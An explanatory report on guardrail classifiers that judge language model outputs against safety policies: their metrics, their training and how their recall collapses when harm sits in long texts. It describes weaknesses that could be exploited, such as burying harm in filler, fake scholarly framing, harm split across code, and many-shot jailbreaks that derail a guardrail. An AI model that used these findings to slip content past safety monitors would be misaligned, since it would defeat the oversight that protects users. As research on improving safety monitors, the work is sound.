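# Detecting safety violations in long-form language model outputs

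## What does a guardrail model judge, and how is its accuracy measured?

A guardrail model is a classifier that checks whether a language model's input or output breaks a written safety policy. It runs as a separate program alongside the model that answers users. Most guardrail models are fairly small language models trained further on examples of safe and unsafe text. The 18 that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared in *TRACE*, a test set for guardrails, have 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

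Guardrails do reasonably well on short text but much worse on long text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful texts inside longer harmless ones. The share of harmful texts that 15 guardrail configurations caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average as the full text grew from 250 to 32,000 words. Interpreting that drop requires knowing what a guardrail decides and what counts as catching a harmful text.

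### Between the model and the user

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, describe the usual pipeline in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. A language model takes a prompt x and produces a text y. The guardrail then computes a risk score S(y). The product shows y to the user if S(y) is at or below a threshold τ, and withholds it otherwise. The product's operator can choose τ, so the same guardrail can be lenient in one product and strict in another.

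Several kinds of program can produce the score. The oldest filters are lists of forbidden words. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes them as transparent and fast but rigid, because they block innocent text that contains a listed word and miss harmful text that doesn't. Guardrail models replaced the list with a language model. Meta's Llama Guard, an early and influential example, begins its output with either "safe" or "unsafe", and *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability of that first word as the score.

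Most open guardrails judge a response only after it is complete. A streaming guardrail instead scores each new token (a word or word fragment) as the model generates it, so the product can cut off a response partway through. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes one guardrail of each kind.

### The policy

A guardrail model needs a list of harm categories and, for each one, a written definition of what counts as a violation. Llama Guard's original policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Under the weapons category, for example, a statement violates the policy if it encourages, condones or could help someone carry out a specific weapons crime, but discussing gun law is allowed.

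Under the self-harm category, one of the six in Llama Guard's policy, any response to a user who expresses an intent to harm themselves is a violation unless it provides links to health resources. An entirely supportive response with no harmful sentences can therefore be unsafe because it omits those links.

Later policies are larger. The Qwen team's policy has nine categories, including copyright violation and the disclosure of personal information. One category, attempts to override the model's instructions, applies only to prompts. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default policy of 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 specific risk types. Operators of *SingGuard* and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) can also narrow the policy, extend it or write new rules when the guardrail runs. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), this is attractive because an organisation can edit a document instead of retraining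 a model. *SafePyramid* also requires the guardrail to list every rule that the conversation violates, rather than give a one-word answer.

Policy-aware guardrails like these are now a recognisable category. *UniGuard* (2026) compares its own model with them, with general classifiers of prompts and responses, and with agent guardrails, which judge a record of tool calls and their results. This report deals mostly with plain-text responses, and most tests still measure the simple safe-or-unsafe verdict.

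### Judging a response is a different task from judging a prompt

In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response falls under criminal planning. The reverse is also common. When a user asks for something harmful and the model refuses, the prompt is unsafe and the response is safe.

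Guardrails judge prompts and responses separately because users mostly ask for content and assistants mostly provide it. A prompt violates the Qwen team's policy if it tries to elicit harm, and a response does if it delivers harm. In practice, the instructions for the two tasks can be nearly identical. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) prints both templates. The prompt version tells the guardrail to look for unsafe content in the "User" messages and to assess only the last one. The response version replaces "User" with "Agent" in those instructions and adds the agent's reply to the conversation.

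Put as a function, the task is

g(P, q, r) → {safe, unsafe}

where P is the policy, q the user's prompt and r the response. For a prompt check, r is absent. The policy belongs among the inputs because the verdict can flip when P changes and the text does not. A recipe for a cocktail is fine under most policies and a violation under one written for a children's app.

It is less settled whether the guardrail should also see the prompt, q. Chen and colleagues give it the prompt and response joined into one text. *ForeSight* (2026) gives the judge only the model's output, with instructions to assess "that text alone" and to count refusals, ordinary help and safety disclaimers as safe. Leaving out the prompt keeps the judge from marking a harmless answer as unsafe because the question was harmful. But it also removes information the judge may need, since "yes, that would work" is harmless or harmful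 depending on what the user proposed.

Reasoning models add a third thing to judge, the reasoning trace, which is a long stretch of working that the model writes before its final answer. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the user asks how to hide mace from airport security, the trace describes ways of concealing it, and the final response declines. In their data, the prompt and trace are unsafe and the final response is safe. A guardrail that reads only the final response would be right to call it safe but would miss the concealment advice in the trace.

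### How long the outputs are

A language model's output can range from a two-sentence answer about the weather to a market report, short story, program or reasoning trace of thousands of words. Chen and colleagues say the traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 run to thousands of tokens. Wu and colleagues let their four reasoning models write up to 6,000 tokens, or roughly 4,500 English words. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that responses to benchmark questions are getting longer.

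Outsiders cannot always see a model's reasoning trace, the longest part of its output. According to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, most recent closed models provide a summary instead of the raw trace, so the number of billed tokens is only a rough proxy for its length. A customer who wants to check such a trace with a guardrail can only run it on the summary.

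The tests have not kept up with the length of model outputs. In two existing datasets that Chen and colleagues started from, responses average 2,000 tokens or less. Some guardrails also have a hard limit on input length; Kumar and colleagues mention cutoffs of 4,096 tokens. Unless the operator splits the text, a guardrail does not judge anything past its limit, so its accuracy there cannot be measured.

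### Four ways harm can sit in a long text

Under the response template, a guardrail judges whether the agent's message contains unsafe content, so one violating paragraph is enough to make a 5,000-word response unsafe. But "contains unsafe content" covers situations in which a guardrail must do quite different things.

- A single harmful passage in safe text. A long guide to packing for a flight includes one paragraph on getting a banned item past security. The guardrail has to find the paragraph and let it decide the verdict.
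- Several harmful passages scattered through the text. A 40-page hiring handbook is ordinary except for four sentences, in four different chapters, that tell managers to turn down applicants of a certain religion. There are four chances to notice, though each sentence is a tiny part of the whole.
- Parts that are harmful only in combination. One function in a program reads the passwords saved in a browser, as a password manager does when it imports them. Another, 600 lines further down, uploads a file to a server. Both are common in honest software. If the uploaded file is the one with the passwords, the program is a password stealer, and no passage shows this by itself.
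- Alarming words that their context makes acceptable. A history chapter quotes a violent propaganda speech at length in order to explain and condemn it. Here the right verdict is "safe", and the mistake to fear is a false alarm.

Kumar and colleagues call cases like the history chapter "pseudo-harm" and note that medical and legal discussions are especially prone to it because they share vocabulary with the things the policy forbids. Wen and colleagues report that guardrails trained only to output a label often fail to tell harmful text from text that is merely sensitive.

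These cases can overlap within one response, and under a real policy some will be open to dispute, such as whether the hiring handbook is still a violation if a later chapter retracts the advice. The evidence on length mostly covers one kind of case. Chen and colleagues' main test set inserts one labelled text into neutral encyclopedia articles, which matches the packing guide or its harmless counterpart. Its results apply to the password stealer only by analogy.

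### Counting the errors

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 responses, of which 40 are harmful and 960 are safe. It can mistakenly pass a harmful response or flag a safe one, and four numbers describe how often it makes these errors.

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful responses that a guardrail model flags. At 75% recall, it flags 30 of 40 harmful responses and misses 10. Some papers instead report the share missed, called the false negative rate, which is 100% minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that the model flags. At 5%, it wrongly flags 48 of 960 safe responses.

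Precision is the share of flags that are correct. There are 30 + 48 = 78 flags, and 30 of them are right, so precision is 38%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 51% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a guardrail cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging almost nothing.

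Now let recall drop to 25% and leave the false positive rate alone.

| | Recall 75% | Recall 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught (of 40) | 30 | 10 |
| Harmful responses missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms (of 960) | 48 | 48 |
| Precision | 38% | 17% |
| F1 score | 51% | 20% |
| All verdicts that are correct | 94.2% | 92.2% |

Precision has fallen by more than half, although the guardrail raises no more false alarms than before. The bottom row shows why researchers avoid plain accuracy here. Accuracy falls by only two points when the guardrail catches two thirds fewer violations, and a program that labelled every response safe would score 96%.

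The mix of safe and harmful text affects a guardrail's precision as much as the guardrail itself does. In Wu and colleagues' data, where 45% of final responses are unsafe, the best guardrail they tested, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, misses 10.6% of the unsafe responses and flags 14.8% of the safe ones. Its F1 is 86%, and its precision works out to roughly 83%. At the same error rates, the guardrail would catch about 36 of the 40 harmful responses in the 1,000 above and raise about 142 false alarms, for a precision of about 20%. Precision in practice would probably be higher, since a test set full of attacks and refusals may well contain harder safe examples than everyday traffic does. But an F1 score from a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in a product where harm is rare.

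Recall also trades off against false alarms. The Qwen team's guardrail has a middle label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. Strict mode treats that label as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. On texts of about 250 words, Chen and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version caught 88% of unsafe texts in strict mode and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. In loose mode it caught 57% and wrongly flagged 4%. A recall figure is therefore close to meaningless without its false positive rate, and this applies to every remedy claimed to raise recall on long text.

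All of these measures also depend on how the test set was labeled. On the Aegis set of prompts, the same Qwen guardrail scores an F1 of 91% in strict mode and 76% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set the order reverses, with 69% in strict mode and 81% in loose mode. The model's weights are the same in both modes, but the two sets differ in which prompts are labeled unsafe. The Qwen team found more of this disagreement for prompts than for responses. They guess that some test builders let a borderline prompt through and rely on the model to answer it safely, while others want to block it. Labels for responses are less disputed, but they can still be questioned. In *TRACE*, three large language models vote on each text, and human experts relabel it only if none of the models in the majority can support its vote with an exact quotation.

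With those reservations, *TRACE* gives a fair idea of how well guardrails perform on text that isn't extremely long. The 18 models average an F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final responses and 66.3% on reasoning traces. The Qwen team describes traces as informal, unstructured and lengthy. Any of these traits could explain why guardrails score lowest on traces, but their effects can't be separated using the averages.

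These scores do not measure whether a guardrail flagged a response for the right reason. A guardrail that misses the bad paragraph in the packing guide but flags the guide because of a harmless remark about knives still gets full credit. Wu and colleagues tried to measure this for the four tested models that explain their verdicts, by counting how many words each explanation shares with the passages that justify the label. The best model reached an overlap score of about 14% on final responses. Part of that shortfall must come from explanations that paraphrase the passages instead of quoting them, so the low score is weak evidence that the models relied on the wrong passages. Still, a correct "unsafe" verdict on a long response cannot yet be taken as proof that the guardrail found the harm.

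## How does a guardrail model learn safety judgements from labelled examples?

Developers turn a general language model into a guardrail by supervised fine-tuning. They show the model conversations labelled with the correct verdict, and each training step adjusts its parameters slightly to make that verdict more probable. The general model already has knowledge of language and the world, but it has not learned to flag violations. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested the 3-billion-parameter model from which Mistral built its Shieldstral guardrail. Before safety training, the model flagged no violations on a test where about 62% of the items were violations.

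### Building one training example

Llama Guard, from 2023, is a simple example. Inan and colleagues first needed pairs of prompts and responses. They took users' opening messages from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences about harmlessness and discarded the original replies. One of Meta's own Llama models then wrote new replies, some complying with the request and others refusing.

Meta's in-house red team, which usually tries to provoke failures in models, then labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned each to a policy category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, with three quarters used for training and one quarter for testing. The categories are very uneven in size, with 4,292 responses under criminal planning and only 96 under suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard therefore had to learn the self-harm rule, including its unusual requirement to link to health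 resources, from about 70 violations in the training set.

Each pair then goes into a template with four parts: the policy, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The correct output is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the model only has to predict one token to give its verdict.

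A policy in the template has no effect if the model can get the right answer without using it. Inan and colleagues therefore altered some of the training examples. In some, they deleted random categories that the conversation did not violate from the policy and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". The model can only get both kinds of example right by using the policy. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise which number went with which kind of harm.

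Training ran for 500 steps, or roughly one pass through the data, on one machine with eight graphics processors.

### From two scores to a verdict

At the end of the template, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score z, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here v is one token and the sum runs over all tokens u. The cross-entropy loss for one training example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token y:

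L = −ln p(y | P, q, r)

where P, q and r are again the policy, the prompt and the response. The loss is near zero when the model gives the correct token a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the correct output has several tokens, as with Llama Guard's category codes, the loss adds up one such term per token. Shieldstral answers only "yes" or "no", so its loss has a single term.

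When the guardrail is in use, the operator can ignore the rest of the vocabulary and compare the two verdict scores:

s = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

where m = z_unsafe − z_safe is the logit margin. Suppose a guardrail gives "unsafe" a score of 3.2 and "safe" a score of 2.0. The margin is 1.2 and s is 0.77. A product with a threshold of 0.5, which is the same as a margin of zero, withholds the response. A product with a threshold of 0.8 shows it to the user.

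During training, the same two scores determine the correction. Assuming all other tokens have negligible probability, the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, if the label is "unsafe", and −ln 0.23, or about 1.46, if the label is "safe". The derivative of the loss with respect to z_unsafe is s − 1 = −0.23 in the first case and s = 0.77 in the second, so the correction is larger when the model gave the correct label a lower probability.

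An example that the model already gets right with 99% confidence produces an error signal of only 0.01, whatever the reason for the confidence. If the first sentence of a response is enough to settle the verdict, the model therefore learns almost nothing from the remaining 4,000 words. A wrong label does the most damage when the model is confidently right, because its correct verdict then counts as a large error.

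Changing the training data can have much the same effect as moving the threshold, even though the threshold is not part of the loss. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a model trained on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones was more permissive than a model trained on equal numbers, labelling some borderline test items safe that the other labelled unsafe. A guardrail's strictness therefore depends partly on the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples, which its written policy does not specify.

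### More examples and harder ones

Llama Guard's successors kept this method but changed the data. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) assembled 86,759 training items, of which 37,976 are prompt-response pairs and the rest are prompts alone. Most of the pairs come from 17,821 prompts, each matched with one response that refuses and one that complies. Of these prompts, 10,551 are harmful, and for those the refusal will normally be safe and the compliance unsafe. A guardrail that used only the prompt would give both responses the same verdict and get one of them wrong.

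WildGuard also learns to classify whether a response is a refusal, separately from whether it is harmful. For a prompt such as "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program, both an answer and a refusal are harmless. Harm labels alone therefore can't be used to detect when a model refuses too much.

An early version of the classifier had trouble with some kinds of response, mostly ones that comply but add caveats or warnings. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write more such responses and added 2,334 pairs to the training data. These responses are far shorter than a market report, but they pose a small version of the long-text problem because one part suggests a refusal while another supplies what the user asked for.

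The Qwen team trained the whole-response version of Qwen3Guard, from 2025, on more than 1.19 million examples, about 59% of them responses. The team had language models write prompts for each part of the policy and paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, such as "how to make a bomb" and "how to make a cake". This keeps the guardrail from treating a phrase like "how to make" as a sign of harm. Models with safety training rarely write harmful responses, so the team used base models, which have not had that training. It also collected reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1.

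Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label comes from disagreement between models. The team split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples so that one leaned strict and the other lenient. Each pair classified the half it had not trained on, and the team labelled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks texts whose classification depends on the training mix, which is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for texts that people would disagree about.

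Shieldstral, from 2026, turns every task into a yes-or-no question. Its template has an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a query such as whether the content promotes violence, and a document, which can be a prompt, a response, a prompt-response pair or an image. The operator writes the query and can change it without retraining the model. Mistral released Shieldstral with open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

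The question format let Calvi and colleagues combine datasets whose categories don't match. Each dataset gets instructions that match how it was labelled, strict for attempts to trick a model and lenient for ratings of response quality. This lets the guardrail learn which convention applies instead of averaging over all of them. The combined training set has about 54.1 million examples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million synthetic texts and 4.5 million with images.

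The 54.1 million examples include the same texts paired with different questions. A harmful text appears with a general question, a question about its category and sometimes a question about the group it targets, all with the answer "yes". It also appears with questions about harms it does not contain, with the answer "no". Calvi and colleagues then duplicate the "yes" examples in new wordings to balance the two answers. In one synthetic example, a message encourages someone to burn a place down while the occupants sleep. The answer is "yes" to a question about encouraging physical violence and "no" to a question about a neighbouring category. The guardrail has to learn what kind of harm the text contains, because detecting only that the text is harmful would give the wrong answer half the time.

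Synthetic examples appear to help the guardrail apply policies that it has not trained on. With public data alone, it caught 46% of violations in a validation set of such policies. Adding the synthetic examples raised that to 95%, although precision fell from 91% to 76%. These results probably overstate the gain somewhat, since the same language models wrote both the synthetic examples and the validation set. But the finished model, which blends several trained versions, reached an F1 of 91.3% on a separate test set written by different models.

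### How reliable the labels are

Three people labelled each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs from which Rao and colleagues built their test set, WildGuardTest. The researchers report agreement as Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed rate of agreement and E is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.55 for whether the prompt is harmful, 0.72 for whether the response is a refusal and 0.50 for whether the response is harmful.

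Harm in responses has the lowest kappa, although the Qwen team found that response labels are less disputed than prompt labels. Base rates explain most of the difference. Only about 17% of the responses in WildGuardTest are unsafe, against 44% of the prompts, so chance agreement is much higher for responses. The kappas and these shares imply that two annotators agreed on roughly 86% of responses and 78% of prompts. They still disagreed on about one response in seven, even though the responses were fairly short.

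Rao and colleagues settled these disagreements by majority vote, dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, and inspected the cases where GPT-4 differed from the vote. The training data got less human review. GPT-4 labelled other models' responses, and the researchers compared a sample of 500 items with human votes. GPT-4 matched the vote on 92% of prompt-harm labels, 95% of refusal labels and 82% of response-harm labels. The researchers regard this as confirming that the labels are good. But nearly one response-harm label in five differed from the human vote, and response harm is what a guardrail on a model's output has to judge.

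The Qwen team labelled most of its data by having several Qwen models vote. The votes reached an F1 above 90% against a small set of human labels, but some noise remained, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. To reduce it, the team trained models on half the data and used them to correct the other half, with a larger Qwen model as the teacher. Calvi and colleagues found many wrong labels in public datasets and removed every example where a language model disagreed with the label.

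Cleaning labels with a model removes careless mistakes, but it also pulls the training data toward the judgements current models already make. If a response contains one harmful paragraph in 3,000 words and the checking model misses it, the cleaning will treat a correct "unsafe" label as a mistake and either remove the example or relabel it "safe". Long responses with buried harm are the examples a guardrail most needs, but cleaning is more likely to remove or mislabel them than short, blatantly harmful ones.

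Test sets also contain wrong labels. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) reviewed 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version of their guardrail, mostly on public test sets. They judged 66.6% to be real errors, 19.4% wrong labels in the test and 18.1% disagreements about policy, with some errors counted in two categories. They built the guardrail and wrote the policy used to judge the errors, so they had an interest in blaming the tests. Even if the true share of wrong labels is half what they found, a one-point gap in F1 between two guardrails is weak evidence of which one is better.

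### What one label leaves out

All four guardrails above learn from a response-level label. A 5,000-word response gets a one-word answer, just as a single sentence does. Training computes the loss at the end of the template, without identifying which part of the response the correction should apply to.

This hardly matters in a very short response. If a response labelled "unsafe" has three sentences, the harm can be in only a few places, and the model can learn from thousands of such examples which phrases tend to go with the label. A 5,000-word response has perhaps 250 sentences. If four of them are instructions for managers to reject applicants of a certain religion, as in the hiring handbook from the previous section, the label doesn't distinguish those four from the sentences about payroll and parental leave. The model could only isolate the four by comparing the handbook with a nearly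 identical safe one, or by having learned elsewhere what discriminatory advice looks like. Category codes narrow down the kind of harm but don't show where it is.

The label also doesn't show how passages relate to each other. A history chapter that quotes a propaganda speech to condemn it is labelled "safe" because of how the historian's commentary relates to the quotation, but a model could fit the label just as well by learning that words like "historian" and "1930s" go with safe text. A guardrail that had learned this would pass the same speech with a fake scholarly introduction. For the password stealer, the label "unsafe" applies to 600 lines of ordinary code and doesn't indicate that the harm comes from one function's output reaching another.

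How much this matters in practice depends on how long the examples are, and most are short. Chen and colleagues list average response lengths for the datasets they used.

| Dataset | Average response (words) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 60 | Has separate training and test parts |
| SafeRLHF | 86 | Has separate training and test parts |
| WildGuardTest | 272 | Test only |
| Qwen3GuardTest | 681 | Test only |

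They measured these lengths on the samples they used for evaluation, so the figures are only a rough guide to the lengths in guardrails' training data. WildGuardTest is probably a fair guide to the responses in WildGuard's training data, since most of both came from the same process. Qwen3GuardTest is less representative. The Qwen team made it by giving BeaverTails prompts to reasoning models and having people label the traces and responses. Its responses are over ten times as long as those in BeaverTails itself, but still average only about two pages.

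### Judging the prompt instead of the response

A guardrail trained on response-level labels can also reach the right judgement for the wrong reason. Lenin and colleagues describe one such shortcut in HaloGuard 2.0, a streaming guardrail. In its initial training data, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses (97.8%) are harmful from the first token. They attribute this to how developers obtain such responses, since a model that will write harmful text tends to start answering immediately. When harm almost never begins later, a guardrail can do well by relying mostly on the user's request rather than the response.

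The 97.8% figure comes from their own data. Rao and colleagues instructed models to comply and the Qwen team used base models, so both sets of harmful responses may well have the same shape, but the same figure can't be assumed for them.

To test for the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues made 332 matched pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe, so the guardrail can tell them apart only by the text of the response. It flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one.

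The absence of reversed pairs is weak evidence that the guardrail was judging the prompt, although Lenin and colleagues rely on it. A perfect guardrail would never reverse a pair either, and one that ignored the response completely would not have got 13.9% of pairs right. The timing of the flags is better evidence. On the harmful responses, the guardrail's first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began. In an intermediate version, 37.4% of false alarms on the public test sets came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, when it had read the prompt and at most one token of the response, that version gave a score of 0.59 to safe responses it would later flag and 0.24 to those it would pass.

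The guardrail cannot be relying on the prompt alone, however. In the same training data, 264,059 responses answer prompts from the harmful part of the policy, but only 144,721 responses in the whole dataset are unsafe. So at least 119,000 responses to harmful prompts are safe, many of them refusals. A guardrail that judged by the prompt alone would wrongly flag all of these. This one more likely learned to combine the prompt with the first few words of the response, which usually reveal a refusal. The matched pairs remove the clue in the opening words, because the safe response in each pair discusses the same topic as the unsafe one, in similar words and at similar length.

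Published scores allow a rough check of other guardrails. XSTest's response set has 446 prompt-response pairs, in which 197 prompts and 78 responses are harmful. A program that flagged only the responses to harmful prompts, and flagged all of them, would catch at most 78 harmful responses and raise at least 119 false alarms, for an F1 of at most 56.7%. The same calculation for WildGuardTest gives a maximum of 54.7%. The table compares these maximums with the guardrails' response scores, as reported by the Qwen team and, for HaloGuard 2.0, by Lenin and colleagues.

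| Guardrail | F1 on XSTest responses | F1 on WildGuardTest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the harmful prompts (calculated) | 56.7% | 54.7% |
| HaloGuard 2.0, first training phase only | 68.0% | 58.9% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 77.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 86.3% | 49.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 89.8% | 69.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 94.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict mode | 92.7% | 79.5% |

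Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard score far above the calculated line on both sets, so they must be using something in the response. WildGuard was trained on matched refusals and compliances, which may partly explain its high scores, although WildGuardTest comes from the same source as its training data. A low score is harder to interpret. ShieldGemma falls below the line on WildGuardTest, but it could be missing a lot of harm, and its XSTest score suggests that it does use the response.

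Some test sets cannot reveal the shortcut. In the BeaverTails test set, 57% of responses are unsafe, so a program that flagged every response would have an F1 of 73%, higher than Llama Guard 3's 68%.

A guardrail can also beat the calculated line without reading much of each response. If the safe responses to harmful prompts are mostly refusals, it can recognise them by their opening words. On long responses, that strategy would produce both false alarms and misses. A request for a famous propaganda speech with a critical commentary may cause a false alarm, because the request sounds harmful and the response opens with the speech. The packing guide with one paragraph on getting a banned item past security may be missed, because the prompt is innocent and the guide opens with advice about rolling up shirts. If nearly all the harmful responses in the training data were harmful from the start,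 the guardrail had little reason to learn to read past the opening.

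## How much detection is lost when harmful content sits in a long text?

Chen and colleagues' long-text benchmark places a short text with a known label inside harmless filler. They call it SafetyNIAH, after "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a language model has to find one fact in a long document. Across 15 guardrail configurations, average unsafe recall fell from 73.1% in texts of 256 words to 23.0% in texts of 32,768 words.

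### How SafetyNIAH builds a long text

The needles come from 17 public safety datasets, including BeaverTails and WildGuardTest. Each is either a prompt alone or a prompt with its response. The needles keep their original labels, on the assumption that harmless filler doesn't change whether a text contains a violation.

Chen and colleagues made the filler by sampling 500,000 articles from English Wikipedia and cutting them into chunks of at most 2,048 characters. They ran a set of guardrails on every chunk, once as a prompt and once as a response, and discarded any chunk that a guardrail flagged in either role.

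The finished texts come in eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The needle sits at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Every needle appears in two texts, one with random filler and one with filler on a related topic. That gives 30,400 texts, 2,200 harmful and 1,600 safe at each length. About 63% are prompts, so the overall averages reflect inputs more than outputs.

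The counts imply that each needle appears at only one length, so the test uses different needles from the same sources to compare lengths. With about 1,100 harmful needles per length, chance differences between the samples should change recall by a few percentage points at most.

### Recall at each length

The 15 configurations come from 13 models, two of which appear in both a strict and a loose mode. The table gives unsafe recall for six of the configurations at five of the eight lengths. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B is OpenAI's open-weight guardrail, and Nemotron Guard V2 is NVIDIA's.

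| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False positive rate, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% to 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% to 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15.3% to 4.8% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 7.9% to 15.0% |
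| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% to 1.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% to 43.1% |
| Mean of all 15 (calculated) | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 13.3% to 12.0% |

More than half of the average loss occurs by 4,096 words, about the length of the longest reasoning traces in Wu and colleagues' test set. So the problem affects lengths that models already produce, not just 32,768-word texts.

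Results on short text poorly predict results on long text. At 256 words, WildGuard catches slightly more harmful content than gpt-oss-safeguard, but at 4,096 words it catches about a sixth as much. Detection by YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the most accurate guardrail on final responses in Wu and colleagues' comparison, drops from 83.0% to 32.4% over the full range of lengths.

The average falls at every step, but three models recover slightly at the longest lengths, though they still end far below where they started. Nemotron Guard V2 rises from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Its false positive rate falls over the same range, so the gain doesn't come from simply flagging more text. Nemotron Guard V3 and Llama Guard 4 gain 2.8 and 0.3 points over the last doubling in length.

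The average false positive rate barely changes. Chen and colleagues describe the 1.3-point change as a small loss of accuracy on safe texts, but the rows of their table average to a small gain. Eleven configurations raise fewer false alarms on the longest texts than on the shortest, and four raise more. These rates are probably lower than they would be on real text, because the guardrails that screened the filler are among those tested. A long real response could contain harmless passages that one of these guardrails would flag.

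### Unreadable answers and context windows

Some guardrail outputs can't be parsed by a program as "safe" or "unsafe". Chen and colleagues count these as wrong, so they lower recall on harmful texts and add false alarms on safe ones. At 32,768 words, unparseable outputs make up 39.7% of the total for WildGuard, 36.0% for Nemotron Guard V3, 7.5% for Nemotron Guard V2 and 6.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The share is at most 0.3% for the other configurations.

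Unreadable answers can't account for all the harmful texts WildGuard missed. At the longest length, it caught two of the 2,200 harmful texts and gave about 1,510 unreadable answers across all 3,800 texts. Even if every unreadable answer came on a harmful text, WildGuard would still have called nearly 700 harmful texts safe. An operator could treat unreadable answers as flags, which would catch more harmful texts but also withhold many safe ones.

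ShieldGemma-9B fails differently, by classifying every text of 16,384 words or more as safe. None of its answers are unreadable, but its recall and false positive rate are both zero.

Unreadable answers can also have causes other than length. Chen and colleagues separately tested many-shot jailbreaks, prompts that put a long series of harmful example exchanges before the real request. YuFeng-XGuard had a recall of 10.6% and gave unreadable answers to 88.1% of these prompts. The researchers attribute the unreadable answers to the examples taking over the model's output.

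Detection may also fail because a text exceeds the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. WildGuard is a further-trained version of Mistral 7B v0.3, whose instruction-following version has a window of 32,000 tokens, according to *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025). The longest SafetyNIAH texts exceed that, at roughly 43,000 tokens. But WildGuard's recall is already only 2.3% at 16,384 words, or about 22,000 tokens, which should fit within the window.

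### Is the cause dilution or length?

As a SafetyNIAH text gets longer, the needle becomes a smaller share of it. To separate the effect of length from the effect of this shrinking share, Chen and colleagues made 8,800 control texts that consist entirely of copies of one harmful needle, so the harmful share stays at 100% at every length.

| Text | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall in points |
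|---|---|---|---|
| One needle in filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Needle repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

The first row matches the average of 13 configurations, without the two loose modes, so it differs slightly from the averages given earlier.

The gap between the two rows grows from 9 points to 42, and Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause of the loss. Their measurements of attention inside six of the guardrails support this conclusion. The 9-point gap at 256 words is also consistent with dilution, since many needles are very short. Prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, one of the source datasets, average 11 words, so even the shortest texts can be more than 90% filler.

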